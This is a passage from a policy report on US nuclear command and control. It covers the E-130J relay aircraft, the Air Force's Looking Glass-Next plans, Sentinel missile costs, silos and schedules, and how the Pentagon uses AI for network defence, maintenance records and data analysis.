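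GAO also criticised the Navy for fixing detailed requirements before development began, rather than planning to field a basic version early and improve it. Navy officials replied that they had no flexibility to deliver anything that fell short of the requirements. They have a point, since a relay that cannot reliably reach submarines is of little use. But the fixed requirements make the weight problem harder to solve, because engineers have to lighten equipment that they might otherwise leave for a later version. The programme office then told GAO that it was in fact developing a basic version first and could make trade-offs. It gave GAO no documents to support this, and GAO found that the programme's papers contradicted it.

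The programme did not release its unit cost, quantities or schedule this year. GAO put the software cost at $689 million, or 3.03% of the total, which implies a total of about $22.7 billion in 2025 dollars. Spread over 31 aircraft, that is roughly $730 million each, including development.

On 15 October 2026 the Navy accepted the first of three E-130J airframes it had bought in September 2024, according to Coughlan's *US Navy Accepts Next-Generation Aircraft To Modernize Strategic Communications*. It is still an ordinary transport aircraft, and Northrop Grumman has to install the mission equipment, including very-low-frequency radios from Collins Aerospace, before ground and flight tests. The Vanguard USA's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for the E-130J TACAMO aircraft* notes that the Navy gave no date for putting the aircraft into service.

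### Looking Glass-Next and section 154

The E-130J will not be able to launch missiles. The Congressional Research Service reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said it would perform the "TACAMO mission only". In 2025 Cotton said that a study was under way on the future of Looking Glass. That December the Air Force moved to take the Looking Glass mission back from the Navy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looking Glass*. The change has affected responsibility for the mission more than daily work, because the Navy's E-6B wing was still flying it in October 2026.

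The Air Force calls the replacement Looking Glass-Next. It could buy new aircraft for the job or add the job to the E-4C, and General Davis said in January 2026 that it had not decided. The 2027 request is $65 million and the Air Force projects $409.5 million for 2028, so it evidently expects real development to begin then.

Each option has a drawback. Aircraft based on the C-130J could share parts and some engineering with the Navy's E-130J, but the Navy is already struggling to fit the relay equipment alone into that airframe. Launch equipment and the officers to operate it would add weight, unless the Air Force left out some of the relay equipment. The E-4C has plenty of room, but an aircraft sheltering the president would have to go where the president is, while one that launches missiles has to stay within radio range of the silos. Five E-4Cs might not be enough for both jobs, and buying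 more would mean finding more used 747s.

Congress pressed the Air Force for a plan before the service had settled any of this. Section 154 of the 2026 defence authorisation act limited the Air Force secretary's office to 80% of its travel budget until the service delivered a report on how it would acquire the airborne command post. The report had to cover the option of expanding C-130J-30 production and explain how the mission would relate to the Secondary Launch Platform Airborne, a separate Air Force effort on airborne launch equipment. The act did not require the Air Force to choose the C-130J-30. The Aviationist's *FY2026 NDAA* (2025) called the provision one of the act's most detailed on aviation.

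Section 154 took no money from the programme. It was meant to inconvenience senior officials, and it seems not to have been enough. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a stricter limit into *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's version of the 2027 act. Section 136 of that bill would let the office spend no more than 60% of its 2027 travel money until it delivered the same report, so the report had presumably not arrived by then.

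The Air Force told Congress in its budget documents that it expected final approval of its acquisition strategy between July and September 2026. As of early December, it has announced neither an approved strategy nor a choice of aircraft, though it may have made a decision without publishing it. But section 154 has probably lost most of its force, because money for a year's operating costs normally lapses when the budget year ends on 30 September.

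Any new pressure depends on the 2027 authorisation act and defence spending bill, which Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle at the same time (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Stopgap funding runs out on 11 December (Defense Daily, *Senate Appropriators' $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*). Another stopgap could delay Looking Glass-Next further, because stopgaps usually hold spending near the previous year's level and bar new programmes from starting.

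### How a gap could open before 2038

The Navy is upgrading the E-6B to keep it flying until budget year 2038. That may leave less time than it seems, because the aircraft has two jobs and the Navy will need it for only one of them.

Once enough E-130Js are in service, the Navy will no longer need the E-6B for its own mission. The E-6B's crews, mechanics and spare parts would then mainly support an Air Force mission, and each remaining aircraft would cost more to keep flying as the fleet shrank. The Navy would have good reason to retire the E-6B early unless the Air Force paid for it or STRATCOM insisted on keeping it. If Looking Glass-Next were not ready by then, the land-based missiles would lose their airborne back-up before 2038.

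Delays to the E-130J would postpone this problem, because the Navy would have to keep the E-6B for its own use. But the E-6B's life would still not extend beyond 2038. If an Air Force programme started in 2026 and took 12 years, GAO's average for major programmes, it would produce its first usable aircraft in 2038. A start in 2028, when the larger budgets begin, would delay that to 2040.

An average is only a rough guide to a single programme, and the Air Force could beat the average by reusing the Navy's engineering or by giving the job to an aircraft already in development. The E-4C's schedule is a more worrying comparison, because Sierra Nevada started with existing airliners and its contract still runs for twelve years, although the first aircraft should be ready sooner. If the Air Force chooses the E-4C for Looking Glass, it would do best to decide before the design review ends in 2029,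 since adding launch equipment later could mean reopening a finished design.

If a gap opened, the president could still send orders to the missile crews, and submarines and bombers would be unaffected. The loss would matter if an attack destroyed the launch centres but left missiles in their silos, which is the situation Looking Glass exists for. The Pentagon could close the gap by keeping some E-6Bs in service for the Air Force, and could commit to that now, while it still has the crews and spare parts.

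## Sentinel: the new land-based missile and its launch network

Looking Glass is a back-up for the launch centres in the missile fields, and the Air Force is replacing those too. Besides the missile, the Sentinel programme includes new silos, launch centres, cables and software. The work on the ground has caused most of the cost overrun.

### A missile and a network

After checking an emergency action message, a missile crew sends launch commands through buried cables to silos kilometres away. The cables also carry back reports on each missile's condition. A broken cable or a software fault in this network could block a valid order, and a security flaw could let in a false one.

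The new network will have 450 silos, the same number as now, but 24 launch centres instead of 45. It will also have three wing command centres (one for each missile base) and about 8,000 km of fibre-optic cable, according to Interfax's December 2026 report *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*, which is based on figures from Northrop Grumman, the main contractor.

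Each launch centre would then be responsible for about 19 silos, up from 10. That saves crews and buildings, but an attacker would have fewer places to hit to cut the silos off from ground-based control. Minuteman launch centres can already take over from others in the same squadron. If the new software lets any centre on a base take over from any other, having fewer centres matters less. Otherwise the airborne back-up becomes more important.

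The missile has caused fewer problems. It is larger than the Minuteman III and has three solid-fuel stages with composite casings. The Air Force plans to buy 634 missiles, plus 25 for development and testing, to keep 400 deployed until about 2075. The first Sentinels will carry warheads taken from the Minuteman III. A new warhead, the W87-1, needs new plutonium pits, but a delay to that warhead would not by itself delay the missile.

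### How $77.7 billion became $140.9 billion

The Pentagon approved Sentinel for full development at Milestone B in September 2020, with an estimated cost of $77.7 billion. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical Nunn-McCurdy cost breach. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) puts the later estimates at about $160 billion without restructuring and $140.9 billion for the restructured programme that the Pentagon approved in July 2024.

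These totals make sense only in constant prices. The Congressional Research Service gives the original cost per missile as $118 million in 2020 dollars. Multiplying that by 659 missiles gives $77.8 billion, so the original total is evidently in 2020 dollars too. The other rows in the table are calculated the same way.

| Estimate | Total, billions of dollars | Per missile, millions of dollars | Growth since 2020 |
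|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 baseline | 77.7 | 118 | |
| Air Force notice, January 2024 | About 107 | 162 | 37% |
| Programme left unchanged | About 160 | About 243 | About 106% |
| Restructured programme, July 2024 | 140.9 | About 214 | 81% |

The $140.9 billion is almost certainly in 2020 dollars as well, because the $34 billion of growth that CBO left out of its estimate is in 2020 dollars and matches the gap between the second and fourth rows. It is less certain that the $160 billion is in 2020 dollars, but comparing it with the $140.9 billion would mean little if the two used different prices. If both are in 2020 dollars, restructuring saved about $19 billion, and the programme still costs $63 billion more than the 2020 baseline.

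Prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, so $140.9 billion is about $175 billion in today's money. The $140.9 billion figure also excludes the new warhead, which the Energy Department pays for. CBO's figure of $140 billion for land-based missiles from 2025 to 2034 is close to this only by coincidence. It includes the cost of running the Minuteman III and excludes Air Force spending on Sentinel after 2034.

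Air Force officials attribute the cost growth primarily to what they call the command-and-launch segment, meaning the launch centres, silos and cabling. They have not said publicly how much of the growth it caused. If "primarily" means more than half, the segment accounts for at least $32 billion of the $63 billion.

The Air Force began designing the silo and launch centre before it had fully settled their requirements. Brigadier General William Rogers, who runs the land-based missile programmes, said the service "kinda took the risk" for the sake of speed, according to Exchange Monitor's *USAF wants to solidify requirements for Sentinel silos, launch centers*. He said this had not worked as hoped, and that the service had to go back and fix the requirements. The 2020 cost estimate was therefore based on incomplete specifications for these buildings.

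Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end* attributes the 81% growth largely to the discovery that the Air Force could not reuse the old silos. But the Air Force announced the switch to new silos in spring 2025, months after the Pentagon had published the 81% figure, so the figure more likely reflects the difficulty of converting the old ones. If so, the only public estimate of Sentinel's cost is for a plan that the Air Force has since abandoned.

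### Why the Pentagon kept the programme

In July 2024 the Pentagon certified Sentinel, withdrew its 2020 Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme.

The official case for Sentinel rests on the need for land-based missiles and the age of the present ones. In 2014 the Air Force compared a new missile with a life-extended Minuteman III and concluded that the new one would cope better with future defences, sustain the industry, be easier to upgrade and cost less over its whole life. The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* repeated that any alternative would add risk and cost. Since the 2017 defence authorisation act, Congress has required at least 400 land-based missiles on alert, so the Pentagon could not have cancelled Sentinel and let the force shrink below that number without a change in the law. The realistic alternative was to extend the life of the Minuteman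 III.

The cost part of this argument is now weaker. Ten years after the Air Force judged a new missile cheaper than extending the Minuteman III, the review raised the new missile's estimated price by 81%. Extending the Minuteman III may also have become more expensive, but the Congressional Research Service's account of the certification gives no price for doing so, so outsiders cannot check whether a new missile is still cheaper.

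### Should the Minuteman III stay, or go without a successor?

Some critics want no land-based missiles. They argue that missiles in fixed silos are redundant because submarines at sea are so hard to find. They also argue that silo-based missiles increase the risk of accidental war, because a president would have to decide whether to launch them before an incoming attack destroyed them. A missile cannot be recalled after launch, whereas a bomber can turn back. Supporters answer that land-based missiles are the most responsive part of the triad. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, says they complicate an adversary's decisions. To destroy them, an enemy would have to attack 450 hardened silos on American soil, and could not mistake that for a limited strike.

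This disagreement is mainly about deterrence, and Sentinel's price does not settle it. People who think the silos make war more likely would object to them at any price. A higher price matters more to people who see land-based missiles as useful but not essential.

Other critics, including some members of Congress, would keep land-based missiles but extend the life of the Minuteman III again. Delaying or cancelling Sentinel would ease the strain of paying for new missiles, submarines and bombers at once. An independent study that the Pentagon commissioned in 2021 recommended studying an extension further. In January 2024 Air Force officials said they saw no "viable" long-term extension, though they would do everything they could to keep the missile in service.

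Sentinel's delays have since pushed the Air Force towards a long extension of the Minuteman III anyway. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) found that the service may have to operate the missile until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running* (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the Air Force asked companies how they could keep the guidance system working until then. General Dale White, who oversees Sentinel for the Pentagon, had told reporters in February that a new life-extension programme was unlikely, but he may have meant a full rebuild of the missile, which is a bigger undertaking than replacing parts that wear out.

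The supply of parts limits any extension of the Minuteman III's service life. The Air Force launches several of the missiles a year without warheads to check that they still work, and each test uses up a missile. One missile failed in a test launch in 2023. GAO recommended a test plan for the years after 2030 that would show how many of each part the Air Force needs for another two decades. The Air Force took the first silo off alert in 2025, partly to learn which parts it could recover for the remaining missiles.

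A silo that is too small or too damaged to convert for a larger missile may still be able to hold the missile it was built for, so the poor state of the old silos is weaker evidence against extending the current missile's life than it seems. But the silos, cables and launch centres are more than fifty years old, and they would all have to last as long as the missile did.

The critics have a fair point that the Air Force dismissed a long extension of the old missile and then had to plan for one. That does not show that an extension could replace Sentinel altogether, but it does mean the country will probably pay for both, and each further year of delay adds to the cost of maintaining the old system. In December 2026 the Air Force gave Amentum a contract worth up to $5.24 billion for engineering support for both missiles until June 2035, according to Airforce Technology's *Amentum wins up to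 $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract*.

The Air Force could also hedge against a gap by putting more warheads on its Minuteman III missiles, which now carry one each. A congressional commission suggested this in 2023 in case fewer missiles were available, and meant it to stay within arms control limits. New START, the last treaty that set those limits, expired in February 2026.

### From reused silos to new ones

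In May 2023 the Air Force approved a plan to refurbish all 450 silos and the 45 sites with launch centres, and to reuse 80% of the existing cable routes. It decided it needed new silos after a trial conversion of an old one at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, according to Defense News' *Sentinel nuclear missiles will need new silos, Air Force says* (2025). Defense Daily reports that the old silos contained asbestos and lead paint, and that a few were tilting because their concrete varied in thickness. Sentinel's greater size was another obstacle.

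The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) argues that building new silos is cheaper and safer than refitting the old ones, because refitting would mean excavating "450 unique structures" whose problems crews would find only as they dug. This is plausible, since a builder can repeat one design hundreds of times and get faster at it, whereas each old silo would need its own repairs. However, the claim rests on the Air Force's own analysis, and the service has not yet published the cost of the new silos. Northrop Grumman was due to start building a prototype silo in Utah in February 2026 to test the construction method before work began in the missile fields.

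The Pentagon has also changed who manages construction. In August 2026 it created Joint Task Force Castle, a unit of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Air Force that will handle land, construction and technical supervision. Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum* reports that the unit began with 18 people. The Corps did the same job for the Atlas missile in 1960. The Corps will now hire telecommunications companies to lay cable, which would otherwise have been Northrop Grumman's responsibility. These specialist companies may well do the work more cheaply, but the government will then have to make the cables, the buildings and Northrop Grumman's software work together.

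The cabling is a large project in itself. Defense Daily's *To Support Sentinel in F.E. Warren Missile Fields* describes an Air Force notice to industry that anticipated 1,600 to 2,000 miles of cable corridor around F.E. Warren, in Wyoming, between 2026 and 2029. That is about a third of the whole network, as expected for one of three bases. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) puts the cost of the hardened underground links at $2 billion. If that covers most of the cabling, the digging and concrete for silos and launch centres must account for far more of the overrun than the cabling does.

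### How many silos need new land

The change of plan requires a new environmental review, which the Air Force opened with a notice in the Federal Register on 9 October 2026. The Vanguard USA, which quotes the notice, reports that the Air Force proposes up to 30 new silo sites at F.E. Warren and up to 60 at Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) gives a different number because it counts only silos that would stand on land the Air Force does not own now.

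The figures can be reconciled base by base using the Malmstrom details that KRTV's *Air Force seeks public input on revised Sentinel plans for Montana* took from the Air Force's project website.

| Base | New sites in the notice, up to | On land to be bought, up to | On former missile sites, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| F.E. Warren | 30 | 30 | |
| Minot | 60 | 60 | |
| Malmstrom | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 120 | 60 |

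The upper limit for silos on newly bought land is 120, although the notice does not give this total. The notice lists land purchases for 90 silos at F.E. Warren and Minot, and the other 30 come from the website's entry for Malmstrom. The notice also gives a figure of 60 for Malmstrom, which probably refers to the former missile sites. If the 30 silos on bought land are additional to those 60, the upper limit for new sites at all three bases is 180, not 150.

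All these figures are maximums. The Air Force still plans 450 silos in total, so at least 270 would go inside its present sites. At up to 12 acres per silo, the 120 sites would take at most 1,440 acres, a little over two square miles. The cable easements will probably affect many more landowners.

According to Hudson (2026), in *Air Force eyes reactivation of dormant Montana missile field*, the former missile sites belonged to the 564th Missile Squadron, and the Air Force filled the squadron's 50 silos with dirt and gravel more than a decade ago. A plan for up to 60 would therefore need some additional sites in the squadron's old area.

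In the notice, the Air Force calls these sites "swing space", meaning room to build while the old silos stay in use. The law requires 400 missiles on alert and there are 450 silos, so no more than 50 can be out of action at a time. Each new silo can take over from an old one before the old one closes. The Air Force needs the extra land partly because the missile force must keep operating during the replacement.

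A draft of the environmental review is due in autumn 2027 and the final version in spring 2028. The Air Force must then make a formal decision before it can build the new silos, and it has not said when construction will start.

### Two schedules

GAO and the Air Force published very different accounts of the programme within a day of each other in February 2026.

| Event | Original date | GAO or earlier estimate | Air Force's latest date |
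|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | 2023 | March 2028 | June 2027 |
| First missiles in service | May 2029 | End of 2033 | Early 2030s |
| Last Minuteman III retired | 2036 | As late as 2050 | "Well before" 2050 |

Of the conflicting dates for the first flight, the Air Force's now looks more likely. The Air Force will launch the first missile from a pad, which does not require a finished silo or launch centre. Its engineers have good evidence that the missile is nearly ready. Northrop Grumman has fired every motor, and in September 2026 the company and the Air Force stacked a full-size missile upright at Vandenberg. They completed a critical design review of the missile at about the same time. According to Northrop Grumman, the Air Force has now approved flight tests to begin in 2027. White dismissed GAO's February findings as out of date, and GAO did base them on its earlier work.

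The Air Force has offered much less on software. GAO found that the Air Force and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, had not finished designing Sentinel's software or agreed how to measure progress on it, and were redoing the delivery schedule. Programme officials doubted whether the company could finish on time. The Air Force reportedly paused work on the command-and-launch segment in February 2025, and the public evidence of progress since then consists mostly of motors, a stacked missile and buildings. A successful pad launch in June would reveal little about whether a crew in Wyoming can monitor and command 19 silos over a new network.

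In September White said that the ground part of the programme had "really turned the corner", because commanders had now agreed on most of the design, beginning with the size of the launch centres. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* also reports GAO's latest annual assessment, which still found considerable uncertainty about the design, construction, suppliers and workforce. Settling the requirements should remove one cause of the earlier overrun, but it does not shorten the construction.

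Fielding the missile in the "early 2030s" leaves little room for further problems. If the Air Force makes its formal decision in mid-2028, it will have about five years to build and test the first silos, launch centres and cables by the end of 2033, and could have several years less if "early 2030s" means an earlier date. Northrop Grumman (2026) describes fielding the system in phases, so the first missiles in service may have only some of the planned functions.

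The end of the transition is even less certain. An Air Force official expected the old and new missiles to operate side by side for at least 15 years. Replacing 450 silos in 15 years would mean finishing 30 a year, or about one every 12 days. At that pace, a transition that began in 2033 would end in 2048, much closer to GAO's date than to the Air Force's.

### Still waiting for a price

By early December 2026 the Pentagon had announced neither a new Milestone B decision nor a new cost estimate for Sentinel. In February the Air Force had promised the decision by the end of the year, about six months sooner than previously planned. White told Congress in April that the cost estimate would be complete in the summer, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that in September the figures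 were still not ready and the Pentagon was considering making the decision in December. Northrop Grumman's announcement of the flight tests, which Interfax reported on 2 December, did not include a decision.

White said in February that the programme was treating $141 billion as a cap and that there was no sign of further cost growth. Breaking Defense's *Sentinel ICBM to clear key milestone this year, go operational 'early 2030s'* (2026), which carried the interview, noted that two cost offices, one in the Pentagon and one in the Air Force, had yet to give their own estimates. White did not say which year's prices the cap uses, which matters because $141 billion in 2026 dollars would be about a fifth less than the 2024 estimate.

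If the Pentagon approves Sentinel this month, the new baseline will be set more than a year before the environmental review determines where the silos go. This repeats some of the risk the Pentagon took in 2020, when it approved a budget before the ground design was ready. The risk is smaller this time because the Air Force has settled most of its requirements and planned a prototype silo. But the estimate will still depend on how many silos need new land and how fast crews can build them, and the Air Force will not know either for certain until construction is under way.

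## AI already in use: network defence, maintenance and data analysis

The new missiles, satellites and aircraft will need new software, but the Pentagon has published little to suggest that much of it will be AI. The documented uses of AI are mostly in work that supports the command system, such as defending networks, maintaining old missiles and sorting data. STRATCOM said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "integral" to its mission. It named three uses: detecting intruders on its networks, analysing large streams of data, and giving leaders more "decision space", meaning more time and better information before they have to choose.

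Officials often speak in one breath of tools they use every day and tools they hope to have. The table separates them.

| Use of AI | Latest known stage | Connection to a nuclear order |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting intruders on networks | In use | Protects the systems, though officials have not said which |
| Planning routes and managing equipment | In use | Moves forces and supplies |
| Analysing STRATCOM's general data | Funded | Could supply information to commanders |
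| Certifying nuclear equipment | Funded | Affects what enters service |
| Detecting seismic and other events | Funded research | None known |
| One interface for Minuteman III records | Air Force has asked companies for ideas | Affects maintenance |
| Research on AI for NC3 | STRATCOM has invited partners, and at least one has joined | Depends on the project |
| Decision-support tools for leaders | In development in 2024 | Direct |
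| Early notice of changes in an enemy's behaviour | Spoken of | Could shape decisions before an attack |

### How software detects an intruder

Traditional, rule-based security software compares files and traffic with a list of known attacks, so it cannot recognise an attack that is not on the list. Anomaly detectors instead use a model of the network's ordinary traffic. Engineers record that traffic for some weeks, noting which machines exchange data, when and how much, and fit the model to those records. The model then scores each new event by how unusual it is. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts an analyst to investigate.

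Anomaly detection should suit a nuclear command network, where most machines do the same things every day and an account that suddenly copies files at three in the morning stands out. But the Pentagon is replacing so much equipment that the normal pattern will keep changing for years. Exercises and crises also produce unusual traffic, and an intrusion would matter most during a crisis. If an intruder was already inside the network when engineers recorded its normal traffic, the model will treat that intruder's traffic as normal.

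Real intrusions are also rare, so most alerts are false. In an invented example, a network logs a million events a day, an intruder gets in once every 100 days and leaves ten traces in the log, and an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless events flagged | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| False alerts a day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Analysts' time a day | 83 hours | 50 minutes |
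| Intruder's traces flagged | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Real alerts in 100 days | 9 out of about 100,000 | 5 out of about 1,000 |

At the low threshold, the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events, but its alerts would still keep ten analysts busy all day, and only about one in 11,000 would be real. At the high threshold, it misses half the traces, but about one alert in 200 is real and one analyst can check them all in an hour. Catching half the traces is probably enough, since a single one can lead the analyst to the rest. If the detector has an independent, even chance of catching each of an intrusion's ten traces, it misses all ten in about one intrusion in 1,000. However, an intruder who imitates ordinary traffic well could hide all ten the same way.

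A false alert on a network takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. The analyst can check another log, call the machine's owner or disconnect the machine for a while, without a deadline set by a missile's flight time. A false alarm in missile warning could leave a president about seven minutes to decide whether to launch. An undetected network intruder can do serious damage, but defenders may still find the intruder the next day, whereas undetected missiles would land within half an hour.

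The difference is smaller in two cases. Some security software can disconnect a suspect machine without waiting for an analyst. If that machine relayed emergency messages, a false alert in a crisis could block a genuine order, so it would be safer to have people decide whether to disconnect machines that carry those messages. An intrusion alert could also change how officers read a missile warning. If the software reported an intruder in the warning computers while the screens showed missiles, officers might dismiss a real attack as a trick, or treat the intrusion as the start of an attack.

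Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, warned an intelligence conference in August 2026 that adversaries could use the most advanced AI models to improve their cyber operations, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). This strengthens the case for automated defence, since analysts reading logs by hand would fall behind attackers who automate.

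Public evidence that the military already uses such detectors for nuclear command is limited. General Davis told senators that the Air Force uses machine learning to watch for intruders. In an interview with War on the Rocks, the military AI analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) cited the cybersecurity of nuclear command as their example of continuing progress. There is no public error rate for any of this software and no public list of the networks it covers.

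### Data for STRATCOM's planners

Commanders describe logistics in more detail than other kinds of data analysis. In a joint interview for DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), Correll and General Randall Reed, who heads the military's transport command, said their staffs increasingly used AI and machine learning to plan routes and manage equipment. Reed's staff also uses AI to predict how weather and sea conditions will speed up or slow down a movement. Reed said this let transport planners give Correll options sooner. These examples don't fully support the headline's claim about "war plans". Correll said STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used for strategic nuclear capabilities and would keep a human in the loop for decisions.

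STRATCOM's main obstacle has been the state of its data. In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) complained of incompatible formats, manual data entry and long waits for the security approval that a new system needs before it can run on a military network. Nearly two years later, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology, because programmes often fail to mature and agencies don't share their intelligence data. When data is kept separate in this way, a machine-learning model can't find patterns that span several agencies' databases.

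The GDIT contract to modernise STRATCOM's network is partly an attempt to fix this. STRATCOM committed to only the first year, which began in 2025, and can decline the six option years that follow. GDIT's announcement does not identify which nuclear command systems, if any, would use the AI the company plans to add.

Cotton also asked for research into three risks: cascading effects from AI models, unexpected behaviour, and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. Indirect integration could occur if an analyst used a language model to summarise a day's intelligence and the summary reached a nuclear planner. A mistake in the summary might then affect a nuclear decision, even though nobody had decided to put AI into nuclear command. A rule that covers only the launch system would not cover this use of AI.

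"Decision space" can mean more time to decide during a missile attack or earlier warning before one. During an attack, faster analysis could save a president a minute or so at most, because the missiles' flight time fixes the deadline. The gain could be much larger in the days or weeks before an attack. Correll said in August that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them. Public accounts describe this as something AI could do and do not mention STRATCOM having such a tool in service.

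Faster analysis gives leaders more time to think only if they use the time saved for that. In the DefenseScoop interview, Correll valued AI for letting staff "accelerate decision loops" faster than adversaries can, and in August warned that an adversary's AI could compress decision timelines. If both sides use AI to move first, each could end up with less time to decide than it has now.

### Sixty record systems for one missile

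The clearest recent proposal concerns maintenance. On 24 July 2026 the Air Force asked companies how an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, could combine the service's records on the Minuteman III. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026), the programme keeps key data in about 60 unconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives. Staff cannot manage them all from one place, so they spend many hours working out when a part may need replacing.

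The Air Force wants a single interface that draws on design drawings, maintenance records and other sources, and shows the results in near real time. It would negotiate with the winning company over how much manual work the tool must save. The first phase would cover unclassified but restricted information, and later phases might add data classified as secret. The notice describes no role for AI in launching or operating the missiles.

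Earlier attempts to build one digital system for the missile's records failed "due to a range of challenges", which the Air Force did not list. A language model is probably appealing because it can read records in many formats, so the owners of 60 systems would not first have to convert everything to one standard. That would avoid one likely cause of failure, but the model would not help if records are missing or wrong, or if owners refuse access.

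The need is real because the Air Force may have to keep the missile until 2050, which GAO considers feasible but risky, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. A tool that searches records can show an engineer the drawing or repair log it used, so the engineer can check it. But a model that forecasts when a part will fail needs many past failures to learn from, and there may be very few for some parts of a small, carefully kept fleet. Its forecasts would then be little better than the engineers' own estimates but would look more exact.

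A mistake here would usually waste money or a spare part, and inspections and test launches could catch it. The greater risk may be to security. Sixty separate systems are also harder for an intruder to search, and a single interface to all of them would be a more valuable target. Records that are harmless individually might together reveal a weakness across the fleet.

This is a request for information, which comes before any purchase, and companies' replies were due in August. The Pentagon has already awarded a related $31 million contract to Air, a company formerly called Govini, to map the suppliers behind the land-based missiles and find gaps in supply. ExecutiveBiz's *Air Wins Department of War Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight Support* reports that the work covers both Minuteman III and Sentinel, runs until June 2029 and extends a relationship that began in 2022. The published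 descriptions do not specify how much of the analysis is machine learning. Breaking Defense could not establish how Air's software would fit with the proposed agent.

Officials have also suggested using AI to predict problems in the command system. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, an official describes analysing historical data to identify trends. The article also quotes an official who acknowledged "some challenges and risks" in putting AI into NC3 and thought that testing and oversight could reduce them. Using AI to predict problems in the system remains an idea, with no publicly known programme.

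### Research partners and budget lines

STRATCOM has also invited outsiders to work on NC3 directly. On 4 March 2026 its NC3 Enterprise Center, which coordinates the command system, announced an NC3 Innovation Alliance. Under U.S. Strategic Command's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) Opportunity* (2026), companies, universities, non-profit organisations and state or local governments could apply until 27 March if they were based in the United States and free of foreign ownership, control or influence. The first research topic listed is applying AI, machine learning and quantum technology to command and communications. Others include detecting cyberattacks, checking that software and hardware are trustworthy, and protecting against electromagnetic pulse.

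Under a cooperative research agreement, the government can share staff, equipment and facilities with its partners but cannot pay them. The alliance is therefore evidence of interest in AI for nuclear command, not of an order for a system. In *A New Collaboration for Innovation* (2026), the Nebraska Defense Research Corporation, based near STRATCOM's headquarters, announced that it had joined the alliance. Neither document describes a specific AI project.

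The budget contains few clear references to AI in nuclear command. The most relevant line funds studies and prototypes of the Air Force's future NC3 equipment. HigherGov's *NC3 Advanced Concepts*, a summary of that line, covers radios, antennas, alternative communication paths and cyber resilience for 2025 and 2026, and does not mention AI. Some of the technical work is classified, so the summary does not rule out the use of AI.

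Two neighbouring budget lines do include AI, though neither pays for the command system. HigherGov's *Nuclear Weapons Support* describes using AI to improve nuclear certification, the process by which the Air Force reviews whether a system is safe and secure enough for nuclear use. A reviewer who relied on a faulty AI summary might approve a system that should have failed. HigherGov's *Nuclear Delivery Systems Tech Exploration* lists machine learning for detecting seismic and other events, alongside work on estimating the explosive yield of nuclear weapons.

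### Finding an enemy's missiles before launch

Scharre and Depp think AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which they say is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. The public record fits their view. The nuclear examples above are small, early or indirect. By contrast, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI decision-support systems such as Maven in use at combatant command headquarters around the world. It cites an Army exercise in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

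The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns of more danger in the Pentagon's AI work, specifically in "left of launch" operations, the military's term for stopping an enemy's missile before it leaves the ground by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. It traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the Army and Navy chiefs, and argues that AI intelligence tools, which helped the United States find targets in Iran, could make pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces more tempting.

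The article's main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. The New Republic suggests that this might not be good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company predicted. Someone who forecast every day that a given country would fire no missile would be right almost every time but would miss any launch.

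The article documents a contract for strategic prediction and a report that Rhombus tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The use in pre-emptive strikes is the article's inference. Better intelligence can also prevent strikes, and Rhombus says its software has had this opposite effect. During a flare-up between India and Pakistan, the company says, the software showed that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it could have been mistaken for.

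The magazine's account of how other countries might react is better supported. It quotes John Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as saying that widespread use of AI by states to find and continuously monitor each other's nuclear forces would be "especially destabilizing". A government that expected to lose its missiles in a first strike would have reason to launch them sooner, or to let more people launch them, even without proof that the other side could find them all.

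Scharre and Depp's account and The New Republic's can both be right because they describe different parts of the military. AI may be a low priority in nuclear command while it is a high one in intelligence, and software that finds conventional missile launchers can also find nuclear ones. The Pentagon could therefore make nuclear war more likely by using AI for intelligence, even if it kept all AI out of its own launch system.

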